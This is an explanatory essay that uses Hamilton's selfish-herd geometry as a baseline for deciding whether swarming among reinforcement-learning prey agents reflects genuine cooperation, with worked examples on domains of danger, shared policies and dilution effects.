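# Hamilton's selfish herd as a baseline for judging cooperation among learning agents

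## Hamilton's selfish herd and the problem of cooperative-looking swarms

In his 1971 paper *Geometry for the Selfish Herd*, the biologist W. D. Hamilton proposed an explanation for why animals gather in groups. He argued that a group can form because each member lowers its own risk of attack by moving nearer to others, regardless of how this affects theirs. Biologists have since applied the selfish herd idea to fish, crabs, penguins and sheep. It is also relevant to simulated agents that learn by trial and error to avoid a predator.

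Such agents often end up in tight groups that move together. Hahn, Phan and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Escape-based Flocking Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated fish whose only reward came from staying alive, and the fish formed swarms. Li, Li and Zhao (2023), in *Predator-prey survival pressure is sufficient to evolve swarming behaviors*, penalised prey when a predator touched them and gave no reward for staying together, and the prey formed flocks. On a screen this looks like teamwork, and it is easy to describe it that way. Hahn and colleagues write that a threatened swarm "collaboratively moves away", although they explain the swarm by self-interest. Mi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards*, used nearly the same reward as Li, Li and Zhao and describe "coordinated movement".

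Cooperation is behaviour that benefits others and that agents learned, or evolution selected, at least partly because of that benefit. Hamilton's paper matters for judging these swarms because it shows how closeness can arise without cooperation.

### Hamilton's quarrel with the good of the herd

Hamilton proposed treating herding as "a form of cover-seeking" in which each animal tries to make its own capture less likely by using other animals as cover, in a passage quoted in Science 2.0's *wd hamilton selfish herds and other biological oddities*. He was arguing against the habit of explaining herds by their benefits to the population. According to *This Week's Citation Classic* (2007), a biologist's blog post on the paper, some theorists held that animals aggregate for the benefit of the species, while others held that grouping gives better access to mates or lets members gauge their own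 numbers.

The idea of the selfish herd goes back to Francis Galton, who in 1871 described half-wild cattle in southern Africa. Galton wrote that the ox has little affection for its fellows yet cannot bear a moment's separation from them. *Herding Behaviour in Children* quotes Hamilton's later recollection that "more holistic interpretations" of aggregation had revived his interest, or irritation, and that he then reread Galton and found an argument along the lines he already favoured.

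Hamilton thought Galton had conflated two ideas: that each animal presses inward because lions take those on the margin, and that every cow gains from the herd because cattle warn one another and can face a lion in outward-looking ranks. Hamilton kept the first idea and treated the second as a separate matter. An animal that watches its companions for signs of nervousness is doing "nothing in the least altruistic", he wrote. He accepted that musk oxen face a predator together, but said his models gave no sign that living in herds requires joint defence. He therefore allowed that some herds cooperate, but denied that the existence of a herd is evidence of cooperation.

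### Four frogs and a snake

Hamilton made the argument with a story about a circular lily pond. A water snake sleeps at the bottom and prefers to catch frogs in the water, so shortly before it wakes the frogs climb onto the rim. They go no further because they fear predators on land. The snake puts its head out of the water and takes the nearest frog.

Hamilton kept the pond simple on purpose. Real groups are hard to study because, as Foster explains in *Safety in numbers*, they nearly always offer several advantages at once: a group may help its members to feed, to mate, to spot a predator early or to confuse it. Hamilton's frogs are neither eating nor mating, and they cannot see the snake coming, so only their positions matter.

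Suppose the rim is 100 cm around, four frogs sit at 0, 10, 40 and 50 cm, and the snake is equally likely to surface opposite any point of the rim. The snake eats the nearest frog. Hamilton called the stretch of rim closer to one frog than to any other that frog's domain of danger. It runs halfway to the neighbour on either side. The frog at 0 has one neighbour 10 cm away and the other 50 cm away, so its domain is 5 + 25 = 30 cm and its chance of being eaten is 30%.

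If that frog, A, now jumps to 45, between C and D, its domain falls from 30 cm to 5 cm. Frog B, which has lost a neighbour, then sees an even better position at 42.5 and jumps there.

| Frog | Starts at | Domain at the start | After A jumps to 45 | After B jumps to 42.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 30 | 5 | 3.75 |
| B | 10 | 20 | 45 | 2.5 |
| C | 40 | 20 | 17.5 | 46.25 |
| D | 50 | 30 | 32.5 | 47.5 |
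| Total | | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The bottom row matters most. The snake eats exactly one frog wherever the frogs sit, so the domains always add up to the whole rim and the average risk stays at 25%. A's jump shrank its own domain by 25 cm and added a net 25 cm to the other three. Most of the increase went to B. C's domain shrank by 2.5 cm, which is a by-product benefit, meaning a gain to another frog from something A would have done anyway.

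A frog's domain is always half the distance between its two neighbours, wherever it sits between them. Every frog therefore does best in the narrowest gap it can find, and the narrowest gaps are where other frogs already are. After two jumps all four sit within 10 cm of one another. C and D are now on the outside with nearly half the risk each, so they have a strong reason to jump next. Hamilton's frogs "quickly collect in heaps", a phrase quoted in *This Week's Citation Classic*. The heap doesn't benefit the frogs as a group, since nothing they do can change the number eaten, so a group benefit cannot explain why it forms.

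### From the rim to the open plain

Hamilton illustrated the two-dimensional case with cattle on a plain where a lion may be hidden anywhere in the deep grass. The lion roars, giving no hint of its direction, then appears at some point and attacks the nearest cow. Hamilton called the story "poorly realistic". Minasandra (2020), in *'Geometry for the Selfish Herd' by William D Hamilton*, remarks that Hamilton's paper keeps its mathematics in the background, but the geometry can be stated briefly.

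A cow's domain of danger is now an area, the set of all points closer to that cow than to any other. Mathematicians call this a Voronoi cell. Zhou, Algar and Stemler (2024), in *A selfish herd with a target*, write it for an agent i at position rᵢ as

Aᵢ = { x : |x − rᵢ| ≤ |x − rⱼ| for every other agent j }.

The cow's cell can be drawn by joining the cow to each of its neighbours with a straight line and putting a fence across each line's midpoint at right angles. Everything on the cow's side of a fence is closer to the cow than to that neighbour, and the cell is the patch on the cow's side of every fence. If the lion is equally likely to appear anywhere in a field of area S, the cow's risk is the area of its cell divided by S. The cells tile the field, so the risks again add up to one, and any reduction in one cow's risk increases the total risk to the others by the same amount.

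If a cow has neighbours 10 m away to the north, east, south and west, the boundaries of its cell lie 5 m away on each side, and the cell is a square of 100 m². If the same four neighbours were 4 m away, the cell would be only 16 m², and the cow would be much safer.

A safer position is harder to reach in two dimensions than on the rim. If the cow walks 4 m towards its eastern neighbour while the others stand still, the square around it becomes a trapezium whose area is still exactly 100 m². The eastern side gets closer to the cow, and the western side gets farther away by the same amount. *The Selfish Herd Revisited* found the same difficulty in larger groups, using 500 simulations in which 100 individuals stepped towards their nearest neighbours 100 times. Their relative predation risk rose by 20%, but after an adjustment for edge effects it fell by 1.2%. Individuals following this rule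 still did better than those moving at random whenever the two kinds competed. In two dimensions, then, whether selfish animals cluster depends on their movement rule as well as their motives, and some selfish rules work badly.

Animals at the edge raise a further problem because their cells are open on the outside, so on an open plain the area is infinite. *Geometry for mutualistic and selfish herds* solves this by ending each animal's domain at the distance from which a predator can detect and catch prey. This limited domain of danger can be measured for animals at the edge as well as in the middle. Limited domains no longer fill the whole field, so their total area can shrink when animals bunch up and their domains overlap. A herd can therefore become safer on average even if no member is aiming for that.

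Hamilton's result assumes that the predator appears at a random place the prey cannot predict, attacks the nearest prey, and takes only one. Galton observed that lions usually come from outside the herd, and Hamilton agreed; this breaks the first assumption and concentrates the danger at the margin. Joining a group can also lower risk through two mechanisms that differ from Hamilton's geometry. In the dilution effect, a larger group does not draw proportionately more attacks, so each member's risk falls. In the confusion effect, many moving targets spoil the predator's aim.

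Field evidence supports the link between domain size and danger. Foster describes an experiment in which Alta De Vos and a colleague towed groups of four or five decoy seals behind a boat in waters with great white sharks, varied the spacing between the decoys and counted the attacks on each. The risk to a decoy was proportional to the size of its domain. Because decoys do not choose where to float, the experiment does not show whether living seals position themselves to shrink their domains.

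Hamilton's argument does not explain why a swarm would move. Zhou and colleagues point out that in earlier simulations built on it, the agents packed together and then stopped. To produce a swarm that travels while staying close together, a model must add something, even if only a predator for the agents to run from.

### Agents that learn

Reinforcement learning is a way of training software by reward. At every time step an agent receives an observation, takes an action and gets a number, the reward. The rule that turns its observations into actions is its policy, usually a neural network, which is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Training adjusts those numbers so that the agent collects more reward over time. What it tries to make large, from step t onwards, is

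R = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + …

where γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Li and colleagues set γ at 0.95, so a capture 20 steps ahead weighs about a third as much as an immediate one. In the work of Hahn and colleagues it is 0.999999, and the fish are in effect trained for their whole lives. In both cases the rewards in the sum are the agent's own. No term in it stands for what happens to a neighbour.

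A survival-only reward depends only on whether the agent stays alive or gets caught. Hahn and colleagues gave a fish +1 for every step it lived and −1000 for a collision with the predator. Li and colleagues gave prey −1 on contact with a predator and a small penalty for accelerating and turning, so their reward also depends on effort, but still not on being near other prey. Other researchers have built in an incentive to group. *Why selfishness can lead to fairness* (University of Konstanz, 2023) presents results from a Konstanz group that rewarded prey for shrinking their own domains of danger. This reward is just as selfish, but it builds Hamilton's reasoning into the agent's goal, whereas an agent with a survival-only reward has to learn whether having neighbours helps.

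When several agents learn at once, each is part of the others' surroundings, so those surroundings keep changing and a behaviour that worked earlier in training may later fail. A common remedy is policy sharing, in which all agents of a kind run copies of one policy. Hahn and colleagues trained a single fish and copied its network to the rest after each episode (one run of the simulation). Li and colleagues trained one network on the pooled experience of all the prey. With either method, similar behaviour across the swarm arises easily, because the agents run the same policy and may receive similar inputs.

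### Nash equilibrium and null models

A natural resting point for this kind of learning is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. If the four frogs are spaced evenly around the pond, 25 cm apart, each runs a 25% risk, but a frog that jumps into any gap between two others halves its risk to 12.5%. The even ring is therefore fair but not an equilibrium. If all four frogs pile onto one spot and the snake chooses among them at random, each also runs a 25% risk, but a frog that leaves alone has a domain of 50 cm wherever it goes, which doubles its risk to 50%. The pile is therefore a Nash equilibrium, although the frogs in it are no safer than they were in the ring.

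An equilibrium can be worse for everyone than another outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, two prisoners who cannot communicate each choose whether to stay silent or betray the other. If both stay silent, each receives a penalty of 1, and if both betray, each receives 2. If only one betrays, the betrayer goes free and the other receives 3. Betraying is better for each prisoner whatever the other does, so mutual betrayal is the only equilibrium, although both would prefer mutual silence. Hahn and colleagues suspect that their swarm is a similar equilibrium, in which swarming corresponds to betrayal even though it looks like cooperation. Their fish would have lived longer if all of them had swum away from the predator, but a single fish that left the others might have made itself the easier target.

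To tell whether a swarm is cooperating, we need to know what it would look like without cooperation. A null model, or baseline, provides that comparison by leaving out the thing to be detected and keeping everything else. Four frogs dropped at random around the rim would all land within some 10 cm stretch about once in 250 trials (4 × 0.1³ = 0.004). Someone who found the heap at 40 to 50 cm could therefore reject random scattering with some confidence, but would learn nothing about cooperation, because selfish frogs heap up as well. Random scattering leaves out every reason for being close, so a baseline meant to isolate cooperation has to include the selfish reasons.

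Hamilton's pond does not keep "everything else" the same for most learning agents. His frogs cannot see the snake, while the trained prey in the studies by Li, Hahn, Mi and their colleagues can all see the predator. Mi and colleagues found that their prey converged on the line midway between predators, and prey that head for the same safe place will end up close together even if they ignore one another. When several fish are within range, the predator in Hahn and colleagues' simulation picks one at random instead of attacking the nearest, as Hamilton's snake does.

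Agents can also have a selfish reason to group when there is no predator. *Emergent aggregation from collective foraging* (2026) trained independent learners to search for targets. Each learner was rewarded only for its own efficiency and could perceive only the other searchers, and they also gathered in groups. A baseline for those agents would have to include the targets but would not need a predator.

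## What must be shown before clustering counts as cooperation

Calling a swarm cooperative usually involves three claims, and each needs its own evidence. Agents aggregate if they are closer together than they would be by chance, whatever the reason. They coordinate if their actions depend on one another in ways not explained by their shared surroundings, including the predator. They cooperate only if the benefit to others is part of the reason they learned or evolved to behave as they do.

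Aggregation is the easiest to show. An experimenter compares the agents' average distance to their nearest neighbour with the average for agents scattered at random over the same space. Coordination is harder to show, because two prey fleeing the same predator will turn at the same moment even if neither can see the other. To address this, Li and colleagues removed the predator after training. Their prey still lined up, so flight from a shared predator cannot be the whole explanation. But the prey may have had another common cause in their shared policy. They all ran copies of it and could sense their own heading, so if it happened to favour one direction, they would line up without any of them reacting to a neighbour. Forcing one agent to turn and watching whether the others follow would give stronger evidence of coordination.

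Whether agents are cooperating depends on why they behave as they do, so neither closeness nor responsiveness can establish cooperation. Cooperation doesn't require closeness, since a prey agent might help its companions by leading a predator away from them.

### Definitions from evolutionary biology

In *Social semantics*, West, Griffin and Gardner (2007) tried to stop biologists from using the same words for different things. They started from Hamilton's classification of social behaviour by its effects on the actor and the recipient.

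| | Recipient gains | Recipient loses |
|---|---|---|
| Actor gains | Mutual benefit | Selfishness |
| Actor loses | Altruism | Spite |

A gain here means more offspring over a lifetime, so an act that harms the actor at first but later benefits it more is mutual benefit. West and colleagues therefore deny that "reciprocal altruism", in which animals take turns helping each other, is altruism.

West and colleagues reserve the word "cooperation" for behaviour that evolution selects at least partly because it benefits the recipient. They exclude by-product benefits because it would be odd to say, for example, that an elephant cooperates with the beetle that uses its dung, when the elephant produces dung for its own benefit. Two species of bacteria that feed on each other's waste are not cooperating by this standard, but one of them would be if it evolved to produce more waste because a well-fed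 partner gives more back. Cooperation thus covers all altruism and some mutual benefit, so it does not match any one of the four boxes.

Waibel, Keller and Floreano (2009) use a wider definition in *Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation*, counting any behaviour that increases the fitness of other agents. That would include the elephant's behaviour and the frog's jump that happened to shrink a neighbour's domain of danger by 2.5 cm. Two researchers can therefore agree on every fact about a swarm and still disagree about whether it cooperates. The narrower definition is the useful one for judging swarms, because a selfish herd can produce many by-product benefits.

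For a learning agent, total reward corresponds to lifetime offspring, and training to selection. West and colleagues care about what maintains a behaviour as well as what first produced it. The equivalent question for a swarm is whether further training would preserve the behaviour if the other agents stopped gaining from it.

Whether an act is a sacrifice also depends on how the actor would have fared by acting differently, not on how its partner fares. Suppose one of two animals spends 1 unit of energy to produce food worth 3 units, and the pair splits the food equally. The worker gains 0.5 units and its idle partner gains 1.5. The worker would have gained nothing if it had stayed idle too, so its work is mutual benefit. Some biologists call such behaviour "weakly altruistic" because the worker does worse than its partner, but West and colleagues reject the label. Similarly, a prey animal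 at the edge of a swarm runs more risk than those in the middle, but it sacrifices something only if it could have been safer elsewhere.

### Three hard cases

If a predator approaches two prey from one side and takes whichever it reaches first, each prey can protect itself by stepping behind the other, over and over. The two stay close and respond to each other's every move, so they aggregate and coordinate. Yet each step lowers the mover's risk only by raising the other's, which is selfishness in Hamilton's sense. An observer who took close mutual responsiveness as the mark of cooperation would therefore mistake this selfishness for cooperation.

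Clustering is harder to judge when it protects every member of the group and has no drawbacks. Suppose a predator can appear anywhere and catch prey from up to 10 m away. A lone prey's limited domain of danger is a full circle of 314 m². If it moves right beside another prey, their circles nearly coincide and each keeps about half the area, 157 m². The move roughly halves the risk to both, but the 157 m² reduction in its own domain is reason enough for a prey rewarded only for survival to move, and its neighbour's gain is a by-product.

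The verdict would change if prey benefited in return from protecting their neighbours. Prey might learn to protect a neighbour because a living neighbour goes on providing cover, much as the bacteria might learn to feed a partner that feeds them. Li and colleagues ruled this out, since prey in their simulation stay in place after a capture. Where it is possible, an experimenter can train one prey among dummies that follow a fixed rule and cannot be harmed by predators. If the prey still moves in beside them, benefit to others isn't needed to explain why.

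The third case is an agent that draws the predator away while the rest escape. A prey that panics and runs the wrong way looks the same. For the behavior to count as altruism, the agent must also be giving up a better chance of survival, and it must behave this way more often when there are others to save.

André and Nolfi (2016), in *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, devised a good test of the second fact. Their simulated robots foraged in pairs, and occasionally one got stuck. Its partner could free it five times faster than it would free itself, but had to stop foraging and wait beside it. To learn how often robots would help by accident, André and Nolfi made the stuck partner invisible. Robots that had evolved with clones as partners helped at a rate of 0.15 when they could see the stuck partner and 0.04 when they could not. The same test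 would suit a prey that lures predators. An experimenter could hide its companions from its senses and see whether it still runs.

If each prey has its own network and is rewarded only for surviving, training should remove luring that reduces a prey's own chance of survival, because it lowers the reward of the network that produced it. If a prey keeps doing it, training may not have finished, or may have been less selfish than its designers believed.

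### What a null model can decide

When trained agents differ from a selfish-herd baseline, the baseline omits something about the agents or their surroundings. The missing factor may be cooperation, but it may also be a refuge that all the prey prefer, a predator that large groups confuse, or neighbours whose movements reveal where the predator is.

Behavior can differ from a null model without being cooperative, as André and Nolfi's robots show. Two sets of robots departed from the level of helping expected by accident, but only one set was helping. The robots in the other set, which had evolved with strangers as partners, had a helping rate of 0.006 when they could see the stuck partner and 0.042 when they could not. They were avoiding the partner, because a robot that bumps into an immobile object has trouble getting free.

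Failing to reject the baseline is also weak evidence against cooperation, partly because there may be too few runs to detect it. Suppose cooperation shifts the average distance between neighbours by a fifth of the standard deviation between training runs. Comparing 20 trained swarms with 20 baseline swarms, at the usual 5% threshold, would detect the shift only about one time in ten. Detecting it four times in five would take roughly 390 runs in each group.

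Selfish and cooperative agents may behave the same way, and more runs will not solve that problem. With limited domains of danger, prey that minimise their own risk will bunch up, and so will prey that minimise the risk to the whole group, so the distance between neighbours cannot distinguish them. The comparison needs a measure on which the two would differ, such as whether prey ever give up a safe position to a neighbour in danger.

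Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution*, built the null model into the measure itself. Their simulated agents could feed one another, and the question was whether parents favoured their own offspring. A high share of meals going to offspring would prove little, because newborns start life beside their parents. So the researchers also counted how often an agent that faced another agent was facing its own offspring:

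selectivity = (share of feedings that went to offspring) − (share of encounters that were with offspring)

If 60% of feedings went to offspring but offspring made up 55% of encounters, selectivity would be only 5 percentage points. Subtracting the share of encounters removes what closeness alone explains, and a swarm study has to do the same.

### Whose gain the training counts

Whether training can produce cooperation depends on whose rewards it uses to judge an action. This is easy to miss in a paper's method section, because agents can share a policy, experience, information or rewards, and each has different effects.

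| Set-up | What the agents share | Whose reward counts for an action |
|---|---|---|
| Separate policies | Nothing | The acting agent's |
| Policy copying | A policy trained on one agent | The one learner's |
| Shared network and experience | A policy trained on everyone's records | The acting agent's |
| Centralised critic, individual rewards | Information during training | The acting agent's |
| Team reward | The reward | Everyone's |

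The third row misleads most often. Suppose two prey run the same network, and one can help the other in a way that lowers its own reward by 1 and raises the other's by 3. Helping would raise their combined reward by 2. But the pooled experience records each prey's reward separately. The helper gets −1 for helping, so training discourages it. The other prey gets +3, which training credits to whatever that prey happened to be doing. Li and colleagues pooled experience in this way, so training gave their shared network no direct credit for helping.

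The same point in symbols: let Jᵢ be the total reward that agent i can expect, and let θᵢ be the adjustable numbers in its network. Training on individual rewards changes the network in the direction

Σᵢ ∂Jᵢ/∂θᵢ,

which adds up the effect of each agent's behaviour on its own reward. Changing a shared network also changes what every agent does to every other, and the full effect on the group's total reward is

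Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂Jⱼ/∂θᵢ.

The second sum contains extra terms in which i and j are different agents, and these terms are the help and harm that agents do to one another. A team reward includes them, but individual rewards leave them out even when all the agents run the same network.

A critic is a second network that estimates how much reward will follow an action, and a centralised critic can use all agents' observations during training. If it estimates one agent's own reward, it makes that agent's learning more accurate but still selfish. *Per-Shipment Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intermodal Freight Routing Under Hurricane Disruption* (2026) separates the choice of critic from the choice of reward by training the same shared policy with two methods that differ only in the critic.

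Under policy copying, the choice of training settings can still slightly favour cooperation. In the simulation by Hahn and colleagues, the learner's neighbours kept a fixed policy during each episode, so the learner could not gain from the others copying its helpfulness. But the researchers tried many training settings and kept those under which the learner lived longest among copies of itself. This favours policies that do well when everyone follows them. With few settings to choose from, the effect is probably slight, but a large automated search could select for cooperation without anyone intending it.

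The speed at which the rest of the population follows the learner may also matter. *Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games, with Applications to Economics* (Angiuli, Fouque and Laurière, 2021) studies very large populations with an algorithm that estimates how good each action is and what the population is doing, and updates the two estimates at different rates. The ratio of these rates determines whether the algorithm finds the Nash equilibrium or the outcome that is best for the population as a whole.

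### Is a shared policy like a shared genome?

Biologists have a well-developed account of costly help between individuals that carry the same genes. Hamilton's rule, from 1964, states that evolution favours an altruistic act when

rb > c,

where c is the cost to the helper, b the benefit to the recipient and r their genetic relatedness, which is 1 for clones and 0 for unrelated individuals. Kin selection is the process by which traits spread because they benefit relatives. Agents that run one policy resemble clones, so it is tempting to conclude that they should help each other freely.

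Clones evolved to share food in simulations of robots by Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), reported in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*. The robots collected food in groups of eight, and each could keep the reward for an item or give it up to be split among the other seven. The researchers combined five levels of relatedness (r) with five ratios of cost to benefit (c/b) and ran 20 populations for 500 generations under each combination. Sharing became common whenever r exceeded c/b and nearly vanished whenever r was smaller. When the two were equal, the robots shared about half the time, as they had at the start.

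Nobody had told these robots to value one another's rewards. The credit came from the way selection works: when a clone eats the shared food and reproduces, it passes on the helper's genome. The 2009 experiment by Waibel and colleagues shows this directly. Teams of ten robots could push small tokens, which paid only the robot that pushed them, or large ones, which took at least two robots and paid every member of the team. In teams of clones, it made no significant difference whether the researchers selected the best individuals or the best teams. In mixed teams, selecting individuals produced robots that collected most of the small tokens and very few of the large ones. (The researchers call pushing large tokens altruistic because idle teammates did better than the pushers, which is the comparison that West and colleagues warn against.)

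Sharing a network is analogous to genetic relatedness when training scores a whole policy by how all its copies fare. The analogy fails for ordinary reinforcement learning with individual rewards, which scores an agent's actions by what happened to that agent. Relatedness makes an action's effects on relatives count, each multiplied by the coefficient of relatedness, r, and sharing a network does not by itself add the effects on other agents.

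Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, tested the opposite combination, in which separate learners receive credit for one another's gains. They gave each of 64 agents a different string of six "genes" and had them play prisoner's dilemmas against each other. An agent's reward was its own payoff plus its opponent's payoff multiplied by the share of genes they had in common. Agents learned to cooperate with opponents related closely enough for Hamilton's rule to hold. Without credit for others' payoffs, all the agents defected. In a second experiment, on a network of separate communities, some cooperation appeared even with purely individual rewards, but less than with shared credit. *Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) defines relatedness by the agents' tasks and goals, without genes or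 a shared network.

Taylor-Davies and colleagues went further and built in neither a team reward nor an explicit measure of fitness. Up to 2,500 agents lived on a grid, ate plants, and reproduced once they had enough energy. Each newborn received a slightly altered copy of its parent's network, which stayed fixed for life. An agent could also feed another by giving it a plant's worth of energy, and this behavior evolved even though it did nothing for the giver's own survival. Feeding was more common, and went more selectively to offspring, in worlds where a meal lengthened an infant's life more, although that benefit accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in how much feeding occurred.

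To find the mechanism, the researchers then removed the agents' ability to recognise their own offspring and, in separate runs, placed newborns at random locations. Both changes weakened the pattern, but random placement weakened it more. Closeness mattered because it put relatives within reach of help. In a swarm, too, closeness might make cooperation possible without itself being cooperation.

One recent experiment complicates the claim that sharing a network is harmless as long as rewards are individual. In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Weng and Lee (2026) placed 900 agents on a grid. Each played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours and received only its own average payoff. The agents either all used a single network or were randomly divided into ten groups with a network each. The single network cooperated far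 more to begin with, so Weng and Lee had to use different thresholds for the collapse of cooperation, 55% cooperative moves for the single network and 15% for the ten. Cooperation under the single network fell steadily as the agents explored more, choosing more of their actions at random during training.

When all the agents share one network, every neighbour is a copy, whereas with ten random groups only about one in ten is, so the difference is in the direction kinship would predict. But Weng and Lee do not establish why the single network cooperates, and other explanations are possible. The agents could see their neighbours' last moves, which allows reciprocity. Agents that share a network also change together, so the network's experience will tend to link cooperative surroundings with high payoffs. "Cooperation" here is the name of a move in a game, and may not meet West and colleagues'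 definition. Even so, the result shows that individual rewards do not guarantee selfish behaviour when all the agents share a network.

### The check to run first

The first test of a swarm that looks cooperative is therefore to retrain it with agents that learn independently. Each agent gets its own network, critic and store of experience, and its reward depends only on what happens to it. The predator, the space and the agents' senses stay the same.

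The comparison is fair only if the separate agents have the same chance to learn. *Per-Shipment Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* points out that sharing a policy multiplies the experience from each episode by the number of agents. Ten prey with separate networks would therefore need ten times as many episodes to give each network the same amount of experience. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021), teams on one battle map won 90.6% of the time with a shared policy and 13.0% with separate ones, even though the incentive to cooperate was the same.

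More recent comparisons tend to favor separate policies. *CocoRNA* (2026), in which several agents design an RNA molecule together, found that a shared policy did slightly worse, possibly because the agents had different sub-tasks. *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (2026) found that language models in different roles learned faster with separate policies in nearly every matched pair, but the gap almost closed once the researchers corrected how the training weighted long and short outputs. If a swarm disperses after its agents' networks are separated, the agents may therefore have lost a reason to cooperate, or they may have learned less well.

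A second run can help tell these apart. Each agent gets its own copy of the finished shared network, then continues training with separate updates and individual rewards. Because the agents start out skilled, a failure to learn cannot explain any behavior they lose. André and Nolfi did the evolutionary equivalent when they started ten populations with robots that always helped and paired them with strangers. Helping quickly declined. If clustering also declines, it depended on something the shared training supplied. If it persists, each agent's own interest is probably enough to sustain it.

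Reciprocity is the main exception. Agents that meet repeatedly can sustain cooperation for selfish reasons, although *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) notes that self-interested learners rarely learn to do so. Some algorithms are now designed to produce such cooperation. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) describes agents that see neither each other's rewards nor each other's policies, cooperate only with those that cooperate back, and do about as well as fully cooperative ones. A swarm that persists when its agents are trained separately could still contain this kind of cooperation, and detecting it would require testing whether agents treat helpful neighbours differently from unhelpful ones.

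## Calculating how much safety a group gives without cooperation

Prey in a group often live longer than prey on their own. Purely selfish prey would get some of this safety from grouping, and a baseline has to predict how much.

### Splitting the risk into three factors

A particular agent dies only if a predator finds and attacks its group, the attack succeeds, and the victim is that agent instead of one of its neighbours. Its risk over a given period is therefore

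risk = f × s × v,

where f is the chance that the predator finds the group and attacks it, s is the chance that an attack ends in a catch, and v is the chance that the victim of a catch is this agent. Assume for now that a group suffers at most one attack per period and loses at most one member to it. Every catch then has exactly one victim, so the members' values of v add up to 1, and the expected number of deaths in the group is f × s.

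Suppose ten agents live apart. A predator attacks each of them with probability 0.10 per period and every attack succeeds, so on average one of the ten dies per period. If the same ten live together, the predator attacks the group with probability 0.25 per period and kills one member. If every member is equally likely to be killed, each agent's risk is 0.25 × 1 × 1/10 = 0.025, a quarter of its risk when living alone. Expected deaths per period fall from 1.0 to 0.25 without any agent helping another.

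In Hamilton's pond, by contrast, f and s are both 1, so selfish herding can change only v, and one frog always dies. But a swarm that loses fewer members than scattered prey isn't necessarily cooperating. Deaths fall whenever f or s falls, and, as the ten agents show, either can fall without any agent acting for another's sake. In *Mechanisms for aggregation in animals*, Morrell and James similarly separate dilution and predator confusion, which benefit every member of a group, from selfish herding, which lowers one animal's risk at the expense of those around it.

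The benefit to the others isn't reliable. Suppose nine agents are in a group and a tenth could join. If the predator attacks a group of nine with probability 0.24, each of the nine has a risk of 0.0267, and the newcomer lowers it slightly, to 0.025. If that probability is 0.20, each of the nine has a risk of 0.0222, and the newcomer raises it to 0.025. The newcomer's own risk falls from 0.10 to 0.025 either way, so a selfish agent joins in both cases, and any gain to the others is a by-product.

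### Attack abatement

Dividing the risk by ten is the dilution effect, but dilution alone did not lower the agents' risk. If the predator attacked the group ten times as often as it attacked a lone agent, it would attack in every period, and each member's risk would be 1 × 1/10 = 0.10, the same as living alone. The agents are safer because the group of ten draws only 2.5 times as many attacks as a lone agent. Brighton, Zusi and colleagues (2021), in *Aerial attack strategies of hawks hunting bats*, state that dilution protects group members only if the attack rate rises less than in proportion to group size. Turner and Pitcher named this combination of fewer encounters and dilution "attack abatement" in 1986. Inman and Krebs, in *Predation and group living*, review the debate over whether grouping helps only when both effects operate together. Both are needed in the worked case, because it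 compares grouping with living alone. For a prey animal already under attack, neighbours help however many attacks the group draws.

Attacks might not rise in proportion to group size, and one reason is that predators have to search for prey. *Fitness trade-offs of group formation and movement by Thomson's gazelles* considers tight groups that are no easier to see than a single animal. A predator that would have met 100 lone gazelles then meets only ten groups of ten, and if it eats one gazelle from each group, it kills ten instead of 100. The drop from 100 deaths to ten already includes dilution, so dividing by ten again would count it twice.

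Most groups are easier to find than one animal, so grouping reduces each member's risk by less than simple dilution predicts. *Group size and predation risk in colonial web-building spiders* reports wasp attacks on spider colonies of many sizes. Among colonies of ten or more, larger ones drew more wasps, but the increase became less steep as colonies grew. One likely reason is that a three-dimensional colony with ten times as many spiders does not look ten times as big. Each spider's risk fell with colony size, though not quite as simple dilution would predict. The study recorded no attacks on solitary spiders or groups of two to eight, so being in a colony of ten was not obviously safer than being alone.

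Many simulated prey can't benefit from being harder to find. If the arena is small and the predator can see every agent from anywhere in it, the predator never has to search, so clustering does not reduce f in this way.

Attack abatement also depends on the predator taking few prey at a time. If each attack on the ten agents killed four of them, each agent's risk would be 0.25 × 4/10 = 0.10, the same as when alone, and with five or more deaths per attack it would be higher. Cooper and Herbert-Read (2026), in *Coevolutionary attack and avoidance strategies in predators and grouping prey*, review predators that benefit from groups in this way. Blue whales engulf krill in bulk and recover the energy this takes only where there is at least about 0.1 kg of prey per cubic metre, so the krill make the attack worthwhile by gathering. Grouping can similarly become a disadvantage in a simulation if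 the predator removes every agent it touches while crossing a swarm.

### A predator with a limited reach

Clustering can also lower f when the predator has a limited reach, r. *Spatial positioning in the selfish herd* (Morrell, Ruxton and James, 2011) defines an agent's limited domain of danger as the part of its Voronoi cell within distance r of the agent. This domain's area is at most πr², and another agent reduces it only by coming closer than 2r.

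For two agents a distance d apart, with d less than 2r, each domain has the area

A = πr² − r² arccos(d/2r) + (d/2) √(r² − d²/4).

The last two terms together subtract the slice of the circle on the neighbour's side of the midline. With r = 10 m, the remaining area is 314 m² when the agents are 20 m apart, 253 m² at 10 m and 207 m² at 5 m, and it falls towards 157 m² as the distance approaches zero.

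If the predator appears at a random point in a field and always catches prey within reach, f is the total area of the domains divided by the area of the field, and v is one agent's share of that total. Morrell, Ruxton and James (2011), in *The Temporal Selfish Herd*, calculated the total and each agent's share at every step of their simulations. Ten agents that stay at least 20 m apart, well inside a field of 10,000 m², have domains totalling 3,142 m², so f is 0.314. If they all crowd onto almost the same spot, their circles overlap almost completely, so the total shrinks to about 314 m² and f falls to 0.031. The average v is 1/10 in both cases. Deaths fall tenfold because the predator now has prey within reach in only about 3% of the field, rather than 31%.

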